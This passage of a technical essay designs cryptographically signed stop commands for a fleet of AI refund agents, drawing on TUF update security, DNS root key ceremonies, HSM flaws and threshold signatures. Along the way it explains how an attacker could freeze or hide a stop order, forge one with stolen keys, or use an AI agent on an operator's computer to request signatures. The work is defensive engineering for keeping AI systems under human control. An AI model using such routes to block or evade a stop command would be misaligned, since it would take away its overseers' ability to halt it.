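When revocation isn't enough, browser makers can send a software update. In 2011, after intruders used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue fraudulent certificates, they sent updates that removed the whole company from their lists of trusted authorities. But this works only if attackers can't keep the update from reaching the browser.

Samuel and colleagues examined the update systems of the time and found that none used signed files to ensure that information about available updates was reasonably recent. Some relied on a secure connection to the server, and others had no protection. Replacing a stolen key was also difficult. After intruders gained access to a signing server at the Linux distributor Fedora in 2008, Fedora sent out its new key in a package signed with the old one, which the intruders might have controlled.

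Their answer was The Update Framework (TUF), which divides authority among four roles. Each role signs its own file:

- **Root** lists the keys that may act for each role and how many must sign. The owner keeps the root keys offline and rarely uses them.
- **Targets** lists the approved software.
- **Release**, now called snapshot, lists the current version of the other files, so that an attacker can't combine files from different dates.
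- **Timestamp** points to the latest release file and expires soon.

The timestamp role has to sign so often that a computer must do it automatically. A key on a connected computer is easier to steal, so TUF gives it very little authority. The key can be used to certify that information is current, but not to approve software or authorize new signers.

To check for updates, a computer first records the time. It then looks for a newer root file, which must have enough signatures from both the old and the new root keys. If it has missed several root files, it checks them in order, so a computer that has been off for a year can still follow every change of keys.

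Next the computer downloads the timestamp file and compares its version number with the one in storage. If the number is lower, the computer rejects the file and reports a possible rollback attack, in which someone offers an older version as if it were new. It then checks that the file's expiry date is later than the time it noted at the start, and reports a possible freeze attack if it is not. It runs similar checks on the snapshot and targets files.

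The specification's order of steps leaves a gap if an engineer follows it literally. When the timestamp file has the same version number as the stored one, the computer treats this as normal and ends the check before testing the expiry date. An attacker who keeps resending the last file also causes the check to end early, so the computer has to test the expiry date of the copy it already holds as well.

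Separating the roles also limits what a thief can do with stolen keys:

| Stolen keys | Can the thief install malicious software? | What limits a freeze? |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Expiry of the release, targets or root file |
| Timestamp and release | No | Expiry of the targets or root file |
| Timestamp, release and targets | Yes | Expiry of the root file |
| Root | Yes | Nothing |

Suppose the timestamp file expires after one day, the release file after seven days, the targets file after 30 days and the root file after a year. An attacker who steals only the timestamp key can keep signing fresh timestamps that point to an old release file, which hides an update for up to seven days instead of one. An attacker who also steals the release key can hide it for up to 30 days.

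*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from Sigstore, a project that helps developers sign software, calls the regular re-signing by far TUF's most controversial part and considers the threat it addresses fairly narrow. That complaint is reasonable for a small software project, where someone has to keep a signing service running to prevent an attack that may never come. The case for re-signing is stronger for an emergency stop, because anyone who wants the system to keep running has an obvious reason to hide the stop.

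When TUF detects a freeze, it reports the problem and leaves the response to the application, which will usually keep running the software it has. A stop system that did the same would repeat the mistake browsers make when they continue after a failed revocation check.

### How long an all-clear should last

Suppose the refund agents halt whenever they have no valid all-clear. If each all-clear lasts seven days, an attacker who blocks a stop command just after the company has signed an all-clear can keep the agents running for almost seven more days. If each lasts one hour, the attacker gains at most an hour. But if the signing service then fails for longer than an hour, all 400 agents halt even though nobody ordered them to.

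How long an outage can last without stopping the agents also depends on how often the company signs a new all-clear. If each all-clear is valid for a time $V$ and the company issues one every $I$, an outage that begins just before the next signing leaves the agents with a message that expires in only $V - I$.

| Validity | New message every | Longest time a stop can stay hidden | Outage the agents always survive | Signatures a year |
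|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days | 365 |
| 1 day | 4 hours | 1 day | 20 hours | 2,190 |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 50 minutes | 52,560 |

These figures assume correct clocks and immediate delivery. An agent whose clock is ten minutes slow will accept a one-hour all-clear for 70 minutes. Slow delivery can also limit how short the validity period can be. Samuel and colleagues point out that if the servers that pass on updates synchronize only once a day, the timestamp file has to stay valid for at least one to two days.

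If the network works, the stop command reaches the agents directly and they obey it at once, even if their all-clear is still valid. The seven-day validity delays a stop only when something blocks the command, so a company that considers this unlikely might accept a longer validity in return for fewer accidental halts.

The operator could also keep the one-hour limit and run a second signing service elsewhere in case the first fails, just as a rocket usually carries two receivers. But either service could then issue an all-clear alone, so an attacker would need to steal only one of the two keys to keep the agents running after a stop order.

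## The DNS root key: signing ceremonies and hardware security modules

Since 2010, the operators of the internet's Domain Name System (DNS) have weighed the same two risks, outage and theft, for its root key, which far more people depend on. They keep the key in safes at two sites in the United States, and volunteers from around the world normally travel to one of them before anyone can use it. This procedure works for signatures that can be scheduled, but it is too slow for a company that needs to stop its agents without notice.

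### What the root key protects

DNS translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A server called a resolver looks up each name by working down a hierarchy. The root zone, at the top, lists the servers for .com and every other top-level domain, and the .com servers point to those for example.com. Anyone who can forge the servers' answers can send visitors to a fake site.

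The DNSSEC security extension adds signatures to DNS answers. Each level of the hierarchy signs a fingerprint of the next level's key, so a resolver needs to know only the root's public key in advance. The matching private key, called the root key-signing key (KSK), signs the list of valid zone-signing keys. The US company Verisign uses one of those keys to sign the root zone itself every day.

A thief with the KSK could sign a false list and then forge answers for any domain, at least to resolvers whose traffic the thief could intercept. Losing access to the key would be just as serious, because the signatures on the list last at most 21 days, and once they expire, resolvers that check signatures reject every answer that depends on them. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit responsible for the key, faced that prospect in April 2020. According to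 ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), lookups would have failed worldwide from July if the key had not been used that spring.

### How a ceremony works

ICANN's affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which performs the coordination work known as IANA, holds a signing ceremony about four times a year in El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has safes, a copy of the key and duplicate hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use a key without releasing it.

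IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven crypto officers to activate an HSM. The officers are volunteers with no affiliation to ICANN, PTI or Verisign, and each site has its own seven. Each officer's smartcard stays in a safe deposit box inside a safe at the site, and the officer keeps the physical key to the box. The officer therefore can't use the card anywhere else, and PTI's staff can't normally use it without the officer.

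Before the ceremony, Verisign sends a request containing the zone-signing keys for the coming quarter. Staff open the safes, and the officers insert their cards into the HSM one at a time. A quorum of officers must stay in the room while the HSM is active. The participants check that the request's hash matches the hash from Verisign, so that nobody can substitute a different file. The HSM then signs the lists of keys. Staff send the result to Verisign, switch off the HSM and return the equipment to the safes in numbered, tamper-evident bags.

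Under the policy, every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which appears in a public document. The PIN doesn't need to be secret because the security comes from the cards and the people in the room, and anyone who forgets it can look it up.

The staff follow a script that lists every step while outside witnesses watch. PTI streams the ceremony and publishes the video, script and software. Anyone present can object, and staff must record any departure from the script. In *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), Kim Davies, who heads PTI, explains that the main goal is to prevent anyone from getting at the key unnoticed, because ICANN can replace a key it knows is compromised.

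Seven other volunteers hold recovery shares of the key that encrypts the backups. Secret sharing splits the key so that any five of them can rebuild it, but fewer cannot. PTI would call on them if every HSM failed. Five dishonest shareholders could not sign anything by themselves, because the encrypted backup stays in the safes. The policy requires each shareholder to prove once a year that they still have their share.

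### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On February 11, 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in El Segundo could not open a safe whose lock they were replacing. The lock indicated that the combination was right, but the bolt did not move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, which set off anti-burglary mechanisms inside the lock. Davies recalls that staff could not see what had broken and wondered whether a colleague had got the combination wrong. They also worried that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open, leaving the ceremony without a quorum.

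*Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) raised the possibility of moving the ceremony to Culpeper, where PTI had a complete replica of the facility. The locksmith eventually opened the safe, and *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) announced a new start about 75 hours after the original one. The delay did no harm because the signatures were for April to June, which left PTI more than six weeks to spare.

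The pandemic was a harder test because most of the officers could not travel. ICANN had chosen them from different parts of the world to make collusion difficult. Its board approved a plan with four options. ICANN would hold the April ceremony as normal if it could. Otherwise it would use only officers based in the US, but Culpeper had just three of those, so a single illness would have prevented the ceremony. The third option was a ceremony run by staff in Los Angeles. As a last resort, ICANN would stop signing the root zone and ask resolver operators everywhere to switch off their checks.

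ICANN chose the staff-only ceremony. Four officers sent their credentials to four different employees in the Los Angeles area, and only seven people were on site on April 23, as ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains. The officers followed by video and could interrupt. The HSM signed nine months of material instead of three, so PTI needed no further ceremony until early 2021. ICANN kept the extra signatures and released them to Verisign a quarter at a time.

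Some people in the DNS community objected. Myasoedov (2020) wrote on a mailing list that using the officers' credentials without them present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that confidence also rested on openness and outside audits. Both had a point. During that ceremony, ICANN's employees held enough cards to activate the HSM without any outsider, so they could have colluded in the way the three-of-seven rule exists to prevent. But thousands of people could have watched them misuse it, and ICANN could then have replaced the key.

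That defence works less well for a stop key. A recording would show who sent a false stop, but only after the agents had halted. A company that copies the three-of-seven rule should therefore secure its emergency procedure just as carefully, because a dishonest insider can use whichever is easier to abuse. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the officers' deposit boxes, on film, if the officers can't attend and the signatures are about to expire.

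Audits may not reveal this kind of weakness. IANA (2026) reported the sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without an exception, a run that includes 2020 if the audits are yearly. ICANN had changed its written rules on April 6, 2020, to permit the modified ceremony, so the auditors had no breach to report.

### Replacing the key

Every resolver that checks signatures has a copy of the root's public key, so changing the KSK means updating machines all over the world. ICANN planned the first change for October 11, 2017, but postponed it two weeks beforehand because data from Verisign had suggested that some resolvers did not yet have the new key. CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017), which gives Verisign's account, supports the delay as a cautious choice. ICANN made the change on October 11, 2018, with few problems.

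The second change also took longer than ICANN had hoped. Wessels and Arends recount in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that, after the pandemic, PTI generated a new key in 2023 but had to retire it because the HSMs that held it reached the end of their support. PTI generated another in 2024, on a different HSM model, and published it in the root zone on January 11, 2025. Resolvers that update automatically trust a new key only after they have seen it for 30 days. If a thief used a stolen KSK to introduce their own key, this wait would give ICANN time to notice.

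The new key came into use on October 11, 2026, 21 months after its publication. ICANN declared the change complete four days later but was still assessing reports that it had affected some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, found only isolated failures. An administrator reported that mail servers running older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, and a user found that a router's firmware contained only the old key.

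When a resolver has an outdated key, its users lose access to websites and complain, and an engineer fixes it. An AI agent with an outdated stop key would run normally, so the operator would discover the problem only when the agent rejected a stop command. To find such agents earlier, the company could regularly send a signed test command that each agent has to acknowledge. The test has to use the same key as a real stop command, because otherwise it wouldn't show whether the agent would accept one.

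An emergency replacement would be more difficult still. If both sites were unavailable, IANA's procedure calls for PTI to generate a temporary key elsewhere and publish it. Resolvers could not verify the new key because the old one would not have signed it, so their operators would have to install it themselves. Davies suggested having resolvers trust a standby key in advance and storing it separately from the main key so that the same disaster could not destroy both. He also asked how PTI could protect the standby key well enough, since a thief could do as much damage with it as with the main key.

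### Keys that an offline root appoints

ICANN's policy requires PTI to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. If the refund agents accepted stop commands only when signed by a key held under the same rules, they could pay the wrong customers for a month. The company could keep its most important key offline and still act quickly by using it to sign other keys, as the KSK signs Verisign's.

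Suppose that at a quarterly ceremony, the company's officers use the offline root key to sign an appointment authorizing operator keys 1, 2 and 3 to each stop refund agents 1–400 during the next 13 weeks. At 3 a.m. the operator on duty signs a stop command with key 2 and sends the appointment with it. Each agent checks the root's signature on the appointment, then the appointment's dates and scope, and finally the operator's signature on the command. The extra signature check adds almost no delay.

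However, operator keys are easier to steal, because staff must be able to reach them at night. A thief who took key 2 on the first day could halt the agents and, for 13 weeks, halt them again each time the company restarted them. To cancel the key, the company would need either an emergency ceremony or another key authorized to cancel appointments.

It could instead have the officers sign 13 weekly appointments at the ceremony and release them one at a time, much as ICANN divides each quarter into signatures that last no more than 21 days. After a theft, the company would withhold the remaining appointments for key 2, and the key would stop working within a week. The officers could also sign appointments for spare keys to have replacements ready. But anyone who stole both key 2 and its unreleased appointments could use the key for the full 13 weeks, so the company should store them in different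 places.

Appointments can also expire by accident. If a jammed safe prevented the next ceremony and the last appointment ran out, the agents would keep running and nobody could stop them. PTI avoids the equivalent problem by holding ceremonies well ahead. The February 2020 ceremony was originally scheduled with a seven-week margin. The company could also program the agents to halt whenever they have no valid appointment, but then a missed ceremony would cause a false stop.

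As with the trains, restarting should be harder than stopping. If operator keys can only stop agents, someone who steals a key can't use it to restart an agent that the company halted for a good reason.

### Stop commands signed in advance

The company could also have the officers sign the stop command at the ceremony, so that no one would need a key during the emergency. Staff would store copies of the signed command in several places. Anyone who could reach a copy could then send it to the agents, even if every HSM had failed and no officer was available.

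A stored stop command carries much more risk than the nine months of signatures that ICANN stored in 2020, because anyone who has the command can use it. ICANN's signatures only confirmed Verisign's keys, so a thief would also have needed Verisign's private keys to exploit them.

Storing extra copies of the command makes it easier to reach but also easier to steal. Suppose each storage place has a 10% chance of being out of reach on a given night and a 1% chance of a theft each year. Going from one copy to five would cut the chance of a failed stop from 10% to 0.001%, but raise the yearly chance that a thief gets at least one copy from 1% to about 4.9%. These figures assume that the places fail independently.

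The epoch number in the earlier sample command limits the damage, because a thief could use a command for epoch 7 only once. But the company would need a new stored command after each restart, and it could hardly hold a ceremony every time, so the officers would have to sign a batch, say for epochs 7 to 20. Someone who copied the whole batch could halt the agents 14 times. If the company noticed the theft, it could make the batch useless by sending a restart command for epoch 21, but it would then have no valid stored commands until the next ceremony.

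The theft would be hard to notice because copying a file leaves no mark. The company could print the command as a machine-readable code and seal it in a numbered bag, as PTI does with its equipment, so that the next inspection would show whether the bag had been opened. It could also encrypt the command so that decrypting it took two people, but one of them might be asleep when the command was needed.

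The officers also have to decide what each command will stop, months before they know what will go wrong. A command that stops all 400 agents would be excessive if only agent 12 were faulty. Signing one command for each agent and one for the whole group would take 401 signatures per epoch, which an HSM can easily produce. But that set would not include a command specific to a fault that nobody foresaw, such as one that affects only refunds in a particular currency.

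| Arrangement | How fast can the company act? | What must a thief obtain to cause a false stop? | What could make a stop fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony for each stop | Days or weeks | Control of an HSM and three smartcards | Travel, illness or a jammed safe |
| Operator keys appointed by an offline root | Seconds once the operator decides | One operator key and its current appointment | An expired appointment or an unavailable operator |
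| Stored stop commands | The time it takes to fetch a copy | One copy for the current epoch | Wrong scope, or no command for the current epoch |

Stored commands seem best as a backup for operator keys. The company could keep a single command for a complete halt in a few well-guarded places and use it only when no operator key works.

### What an HSM protects

Malware can copy an operator key stored as a file on an ordinary computer. If the key is in an HSM, the computer sends the HSM a message and gets back only a signature. The HSM can also erase its keys if its sensors detect someone trying to open it.

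The US government standard FIPS 140-2 sets four levels of protection. Level 1 requires no special physical security. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence, and level 3 also requires the device to detect and respond to attempts to open it. At level 4, the protection must surround the device completely, and the device must also withstand or respond to abnormal voltages and temperatures.

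ICANN's policy used to require level 4. It now also accepts level 3 under the newer standard, FIPS 140-3, even if the laboratory has not finished its review. PTI can probably accept this lower assurance because the HSM is kept in a safe in a guarded room. An operator's HSM in an ordinary office depends more on its built-in protections.

Certification has not prevented serious flaws. One kind involves the commands that an HSM accepts. HSMs need some way to make backups, so many can "wrap" a key, which means exporting it in encrypted form. In *On the Security of PKCS #11* (2003), Jolyon Clulow examined a standard set of HSM commands and showed that two legitimate ones could together reveal a secret key. The attacker asks the HSM to wrap the secret key $k_1$ with another key, $k_2$, then asks it to decrypt the result as if it were an ordinary message:

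$$c = \text{Wrap}(k_2, k_1), \qquad \text{Decrypt}(k_2, c) = k_1.$$

The HSM returns $k_1$ in readable form. The owner can prevent this by never letting one key do both jobs. Yet in 2010 Matteo Bortolozzo and colleagues tested 17 commercial security tokens that used the same standard and found nine vulnerable to attack. The other eight had severely restricted functions.

A key can also be weak from the start. In 2017 Matus Nemec and colleagues described ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon chips generated RSA keys. The chips chose prime numbers with a recognizable structure, so an attacker could compute some private keys from the public keys alone. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost about $40,000 in the worst case. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

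Two researchers at the hardware wallet maker Ledger, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, showed in 2019 that an attacker could take over one manufacturer's HSM across a network without logging in. They extracted its keys and administrator credentials and installed altered firmware that remained in place after an update. The manufacturer fixed the flaws after the researchers reported them.

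EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of NinjaLab published in 2024, requires the attacker to have the device. Roche measured the electromagnetic signals from an Infineon chip as it made signatures and worked out the private key from tiny differences in timing. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level certifications. It affected YubiKey security keys and a small HSM from the maker of YubiKey, both of which a business might give to an operator on night duty.

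According to a 2025 vulnerability notice for several nShield HSMs made by Entrust, someone with physical access could remove the tamper label and screws undamaged and reach parts inside the casing without leaving evidence. That doesn't mean they could extract a key, but it matters to anyone who, like PTI, plans to replace the key after detecting an intrusion, because the intrusion might not be visible.

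An attacker would need physical access, skill and laboratory equipment to use EUCLEAK, but could exploit ROCA remotely. A company could reduce its exposure by using HSMs from two manufacturers for different operator keys, so that one flaw doesn't compromise them all. It would also have to ensure that a flaw in one model didn't force it to revoke every key at once.

### When an HSM signs for an intruder

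An attacker who controls the computer connected to an HSM may be able to request a signature without extracting the key, because the HSM signs whatever an authorized session sends.

This appears to be how intruders obtained the fraudulent DigiNotar certificates in 2011. *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's investigation report, found that the intruders had gained administrator access to all of the servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in HSMs that staff activated with smartcards. The intruders nevertheless produced at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's domains that someone used to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

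DigiNotar could provide almost no records of when staff had used the smartcards, except for one card that had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. If staff had left a card in a reader or a session open, the HSM would have signed requests from anyone who controlled the server. The intruders had also tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar generally kept on the same servers. The company could not be sure it knew of every fraudulent certificate, and it could not revoke a certificate without knowing its serial number.

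Attackers can also obtain signatures without breaking into the signer's computers. In September 2026, attackers took control of the registries for Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa and changed the DNS records of selected domains. This let them pass the automated checks of two certificate authorities and obtain at least 12 certificates for Google and YouTube domains, according to Akamai's *When DNS Trust Breaks*. Google found no sign that anyone had breached the authorities themselves. The root key might not have prevented the attack, because it is used to authenticate a registry's key, not to check that every record the registry publishes is true.

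PTI reduces the risk of unauthorized signatures by keeping the HSM switched off for most of the year and having witnesses present when it is on. An operator's HSM has to be ready at any hour, which leaves it closer to DigiNotar's position. Malware on the operator's computer, or an AI agent with access to that computer, could request a stop command. Requiring someone to press a button on the HSM would block a purely remote request, but the operator might still approve the wrong command if her screen showed false information.

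The company can at least limit what the HSM will sign. Some HSMs can run code installed by the owner, and this code could check each message and reject anything except a stop command for the refund agents in the current epoch. An intruder could still halt the agents, but could not use the same HSM to restart them or authorize a new operator key. The HSM could also count its signatures, so that investigators would know if the company's records were missing one. The extra code would need careful review, since a bug could block a genuine stop command.

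## The 2025 cryptographers' election: threshold keys and a missing keyholder

If a company requires several keyholders with separate HSMs to approve a stop, an intruder on one operator's computer can't trigger one, but missing keyholders can block a genuine stop. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the leading academic conferences on cryptography, had to throw out its 2025 election because one of three keyholders had lost a key.

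### An election nobody could count

IACR (2025) announced an election for three directorships and four officer posts. Members voted through Helios, an online system that adds up the ballots while they are still encrypted and decrypts only the totals. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each holding part of the decryption key. Decryption required all three parts, so no two trustees could secretly read the votes.

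After voting ended, two trustees supplied their parts. The third had irretrievably lost his private key, which IACR described on November 21 as "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". IACR voided the election and began a new one that day with the same candidates, closing on December 20. It also promised written instructions for trustees and a new rule requiring only two of the three. The trustee who lost his key resigned, and Michel Abdalla, then IACR's president, replaced him.

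The old rule reflected a long-standing worry about insiders. According to heise online's *WTF*, IACR apparently considered collusion between trustees a much greater risk than locking itself out. When IACR tried out Helios in 2010, Haber, Benaloh and Halevi judged in *The Helios e-Voting Demo for the IACR* (2010) that outsiders had little reason to attack the election, while officers had more at stake and were likely to be candidates themselves. The software also limited the choice, because Helios has no two-of-three setting, according to *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever.

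The new rule gives up some protection against collusion and theft. Suppose each trustee has a 1% chance of losing their key and a 1% chance of having it stolen, all independent. If the count requires all three keys, it fails in about 3% of elections, and a thief gets all three keys in one election in a million. If any two keys are enough, the chance of a failed count and the chance of a successful theft are each about 0.03%. Theft is then about 300 times more likely to succeed, but a failed count is about 100 times less likely, which seems a good trade for a learned society.

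Helios can support a two-of-three rule without changing how it decrypts. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira describe three trustees around a table who each give a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then have all three keys between them. This method becomes clumsy in larger groups, because a three-of-five version would need ten separate keys, and each trustee would hold six of them.

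### Splitting a key into points on a line

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method of splitting a key that gives each holder a single number. For a two-of-three split, the owner of the key draws a straight line whose height at zero is the key, and gives each holder the line's height at a different position. Any two holders can work out the line, and therefore the key, from their numbers, but one holder alone can't.

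Here is an example with tiny numbers, in which every result is the remainder after division by 13. The key is 7, and the owner picks the slope 4 at random:

$$f(x) = 7 + 4x \pmod{13}, \qquad f(1) = 11, \quad f(2) = 2, \quad f(3) = 6.$$

Holders 1 and 2 recover the key by doubling the first share and subtracting the second: $2 \times 11 - 2 = 20$, which leaves 7. Holders 2 and 3 use different multipliers: $3 \times 2 - 2 \times 6 = -6$, which is also 7 because $-6 + 13 = 7$. The multiplier for holder $i$ in a group of signers is

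$$\lambda_i = \prod_{j \neq i} \frac{j}{j - i},$$

where $j$ runs over the other members of the group.

Holder 1 learns nothing about the key from their share alone, because the share 11 fits every possible key from 0 to 12, each with a different slope. Real systems replace 13 with a prime number about 76 digits long. A three-of-five split uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

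To use the key with this method, the holders have to combine their shares on one computer, where malware can copy it. That risk may be acceptable for a disaster that might never happen, which is how PTI would use the recovery shares for the DNS root, but it makes the method a poor way to sign stop commands regularly.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

In a threshold signature scheme, the keyholders sign together without the whole key ever existing in one place. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies such a scheme for the Schnorr signatures described earlier. It is an informational document, not a formal internet standard.

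FROST works because the main step of a Schnorr signature, $s = r + cx$, uses only addition and multiplication, so each holder can compute part of the sum with their own share, $x_i$. A coordinator, which can be an ordinary server, passes messages between the holders.

In round one, each participating holder picks two fresh secret numbers, $d_i$ and $e_i$, and sends the coordinator the matching points $D_i = d_iG$ and $E_i = e_iG$. In round two, the coordinator sends everyone the message $m$ and the full list of points, $B$. Each holder computes

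$$\rho_i = H(i, m, B), \qquad R = \sum_i (D_i + \rho_i E_i), \qquad c = H(R, P, m),$$

and sends back

$$z_i = d_i + \rho_i e_i + c\,\lambda_i x_i.$$

The coordinator adds the answers to get $s$. Multiplying each share by its $\lambda_i$ and adding the results gives the key $x$, so $s$ is what a single signer with the whole key would have computed. The refund agents can check the pair $(R, s)$ as an ordinary Schnorr signature.

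Suppose holders 1 and 2 sign with the earlier shares, their random parts $d_i + \rho_i e_i$ are 4 and 5, and $c$ is 3. Holder 1 sends $4 + 3 \times 2 \times 11 = 70$, which leaves 5 after dividing by 13. Holder 2 sends $5 - 3 \times 2 = -1$, which becomes 12. Their sum is 17, which leaves 4. A signer with the whole key would have computed $9 + 3 \times 7 = 30$, which also leaves 4.

The factor $\rho_i$ ties each answer to one message and one group of signers. Without it, a dishonest holder could open many signing sessions at once and combine the honest holders' answers into a signature on a message they never approved.

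Holders' devices can carry out round one in advance and store the results, leaving only one exchange for the emergency. But a device must never reuse a pair of secret numbers, because three answers made with the same pair can be enough to reveal its share. Restoring a device from an old backup could cause it to reuse a pair.

### Who creates the shares?

If one computer creates the key and then splits it, whoever controls that computer can keep a copy. To avoid this, the holders can create the key jointly. In the simplest version, each picks a secret $x_i$ and publishes $P_i = x_iG$, and the sum of these points becomes the joint public key.

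A cheat who publishes last can take over the key. After seeing $P_1$ and $P_2$, the cheat picks a number $x$ and publishes

$$P_3 = xG - P_1 - P_2.$$

The three points now add up to $xG$, so the cheat alone knows the private key. The usual defence is to make each holder prove they know the secret behind their own point. The cheat can't do this, because nobody knows the secret behind $P_3$.

Benaloh and colleagues found that a published design for threshold elections was vulnerable to a version of this attack when most of the trustees were dishonest. Belenios, a voting system that cites the design, avoided the flaw because it also requires a proof from each trustee. Benaloh and colleagues also say that when every key is required, creating the joint key takes about a dozen lines of code, which a knowledgeable trustee can read during the ceremony. A true threshold version needs several rounds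 of secret messages and much more code. A speaker on Security Cryptography Whatever said that introducing threshold cryptography has never made anything easier.

### Signing when some holders stall

FROST has a practical weakness in an emergency. Each signer's response in round two depends on the list of signers from round one, so the coordinator has to choose the group before round two begins. If one member then goes silent or sends an invalid response, the attempt fails and the coordinator has to start again.

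When three of five keyholders are needed, there are only ten possible groups to try. Liquid, a payment network built by Blockstream, needs 11 of its 15 signers, which makes 1,365 possible groups. If four signers are faulty, only one of those groups will work. Blockstream's paper *ROAST* explains that automated signing software would therefore not reliably produce a signature, even with 11 willing signers.

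Blockstream's solution, ROAST, is a layer on top of FROST that runs several signing sessions at once. The coordinator keeps a list of signers who have answered everything so far. As soon as the list has enough signers, the coordinator starts a session with them and takes them off the list. A signer who sends a correct answer, along with new round-one points so that the next session can start immediately, goes back on the list. A signer who stalls stays off it.

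Each faulty signer can therefore hold up only one session. If $t$ of $n$ signers are enough and at least $t$ are honest, at most $n - t$ are faulty, so the coordinator never needs more than $n - t + 1$ sessions. For Liquid, the maximum is five sessions instead of 1,365. Blockstream also tested a group of 100 signers in which 67 had to sign and 33 tried to block the signature, and reported that the method scaled well.

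With ROAST, a keyholder who opens the request to stop the refund agents and then falls asleep again wouldn't delay the others. ROAST can't help if only two of the required three keyholders are awake. The company would also need a second coordinator, because otherwise one server failure would block the stop.

### One joint signature or several separate ones?

The company could avoid this complexity by giving each keyholder an ordinary key and programming the agents to obey a stop command with any three valid signatures.

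| | Three separate signatures | One threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| What each agent stores | Five public keys and the three-of-five rule | One public key |
| Size, using Ed25519 | 192 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Record of who approved | In the command | Only in the coordinator's records |
| When holders can sign | At any time, in any order | While a session is open |
| Replacing a keyholder | Every agent needs a new list | Holders create new shares, and agents need no change |

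Accountability is the main reason to prefer separate signatures. If three insiders cause a false stop, each signature identifies the key that made it. With a threshold signature, the insiders could run their own coordinator and leave no record of who took part. Separate signatures also work with ordinary HSMs, many of which don't support FROST.

The threshold signature saves 128 bytes and two signature checks, which hardly matters for a stop command. Its main advantage is that the agents' public key stays the same when staff leave. The company can get a similar benefit by using an offline root key to appoint the five keyholders. Separate signatures therefore look better for the refund agents, while a threshold signature suits a device that can check only one signature and is hard to update.

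### Standards and quantum computers

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of its first call for submissions of threshold schemes, which covers threshold versions of algorithms it has already standardized as well as newer kinds of cryptography. NIST wants to study the designs before it recommends any, so a company that adopts FROST now has no NIST standard for threshold signing to follow.

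A large enough quantum computer could calculate a Schnorr private key from the public key, and splitting the private key into shares would not prevent this. Signing with ML-DSA, NIST's main replacement for vulnerable signature schemes, is harder to split among several keyholders. An ML-DSA signer makes a candidate signature, checks whether it would leak information about the key, and often has to discard it and try again. Several keyholders would have to make that check together without showing each other the discarded candidates.

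Threshold Raccoon, which Rafael del Pino and colleagues presented in 2024, supports up to 1,024 signers, but its signatures are about 13 kilobytes and ordinary ML-DSA software can't check them. In 2025 Giacomo Borin and colleagues described a threshold scheme for up to six keyholders that produces ordinary ML-DSA signatures. Few people have used either design in practice.

Separate signatures avoid the problem. Three ML-DSA signatures at the middle security level total just under 10 kilobytes, which is a lot to send over a railway radio but very little for a server.

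### How many keyholders should it take?

If a stop command needs signatures from $t$ of $n$ keyholders, a forger has to steal $t$ keys, and a legitimate command fails when $n - t + 1$ holders are absent or refuse to sign.

Suppose there are five keyholders, each reachable with probability $p$ when the company needs them, and each with a 1% chance of having their key stolen during the year. If all of these events are independent, then

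$$P(\text{failed stop}) = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}, \qquad P(\text{forgery}) = \sum_{k=t}^{5} \binom{5}{k} 0.01^k \, 0.99^{5-k}.$$

The table uses $p = 0.9$ for the daytime and $p = 0.5$ for the night.

| Rule | Absences that block a stop | Failed stop by day | Failed stop at night | Thief can forge a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 5 | 0.001% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| 2-of-5 | 4 | 0.046% | 19% | 0.098% |
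| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.86% | 50% | about 0.001% |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 8.1% | 81% | 1 in 20 million |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 41% | 97% | 1 in 10 billion |

A 3-of-5 rule looks like a sensible compromise by day, but it fails half the time at night, when each keyholder has an even chance of answering. A 5-of-5 rule, which like IACR's requires every keyholder, is a poor choice at any hour. Its extra protection against theft is worth little because the chance of forgery under the 3-of-5 rule is already one in 100,000.

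A two-of-five threshold would suit the refund agents better if a false stop only delays some payments. It would be risky for restarts, because two pairs of keyholders who disagreed could each send valid commands. With a three-of-five threshold, any two groups large enough to send a command share at least one member.

### When keyholders fail together

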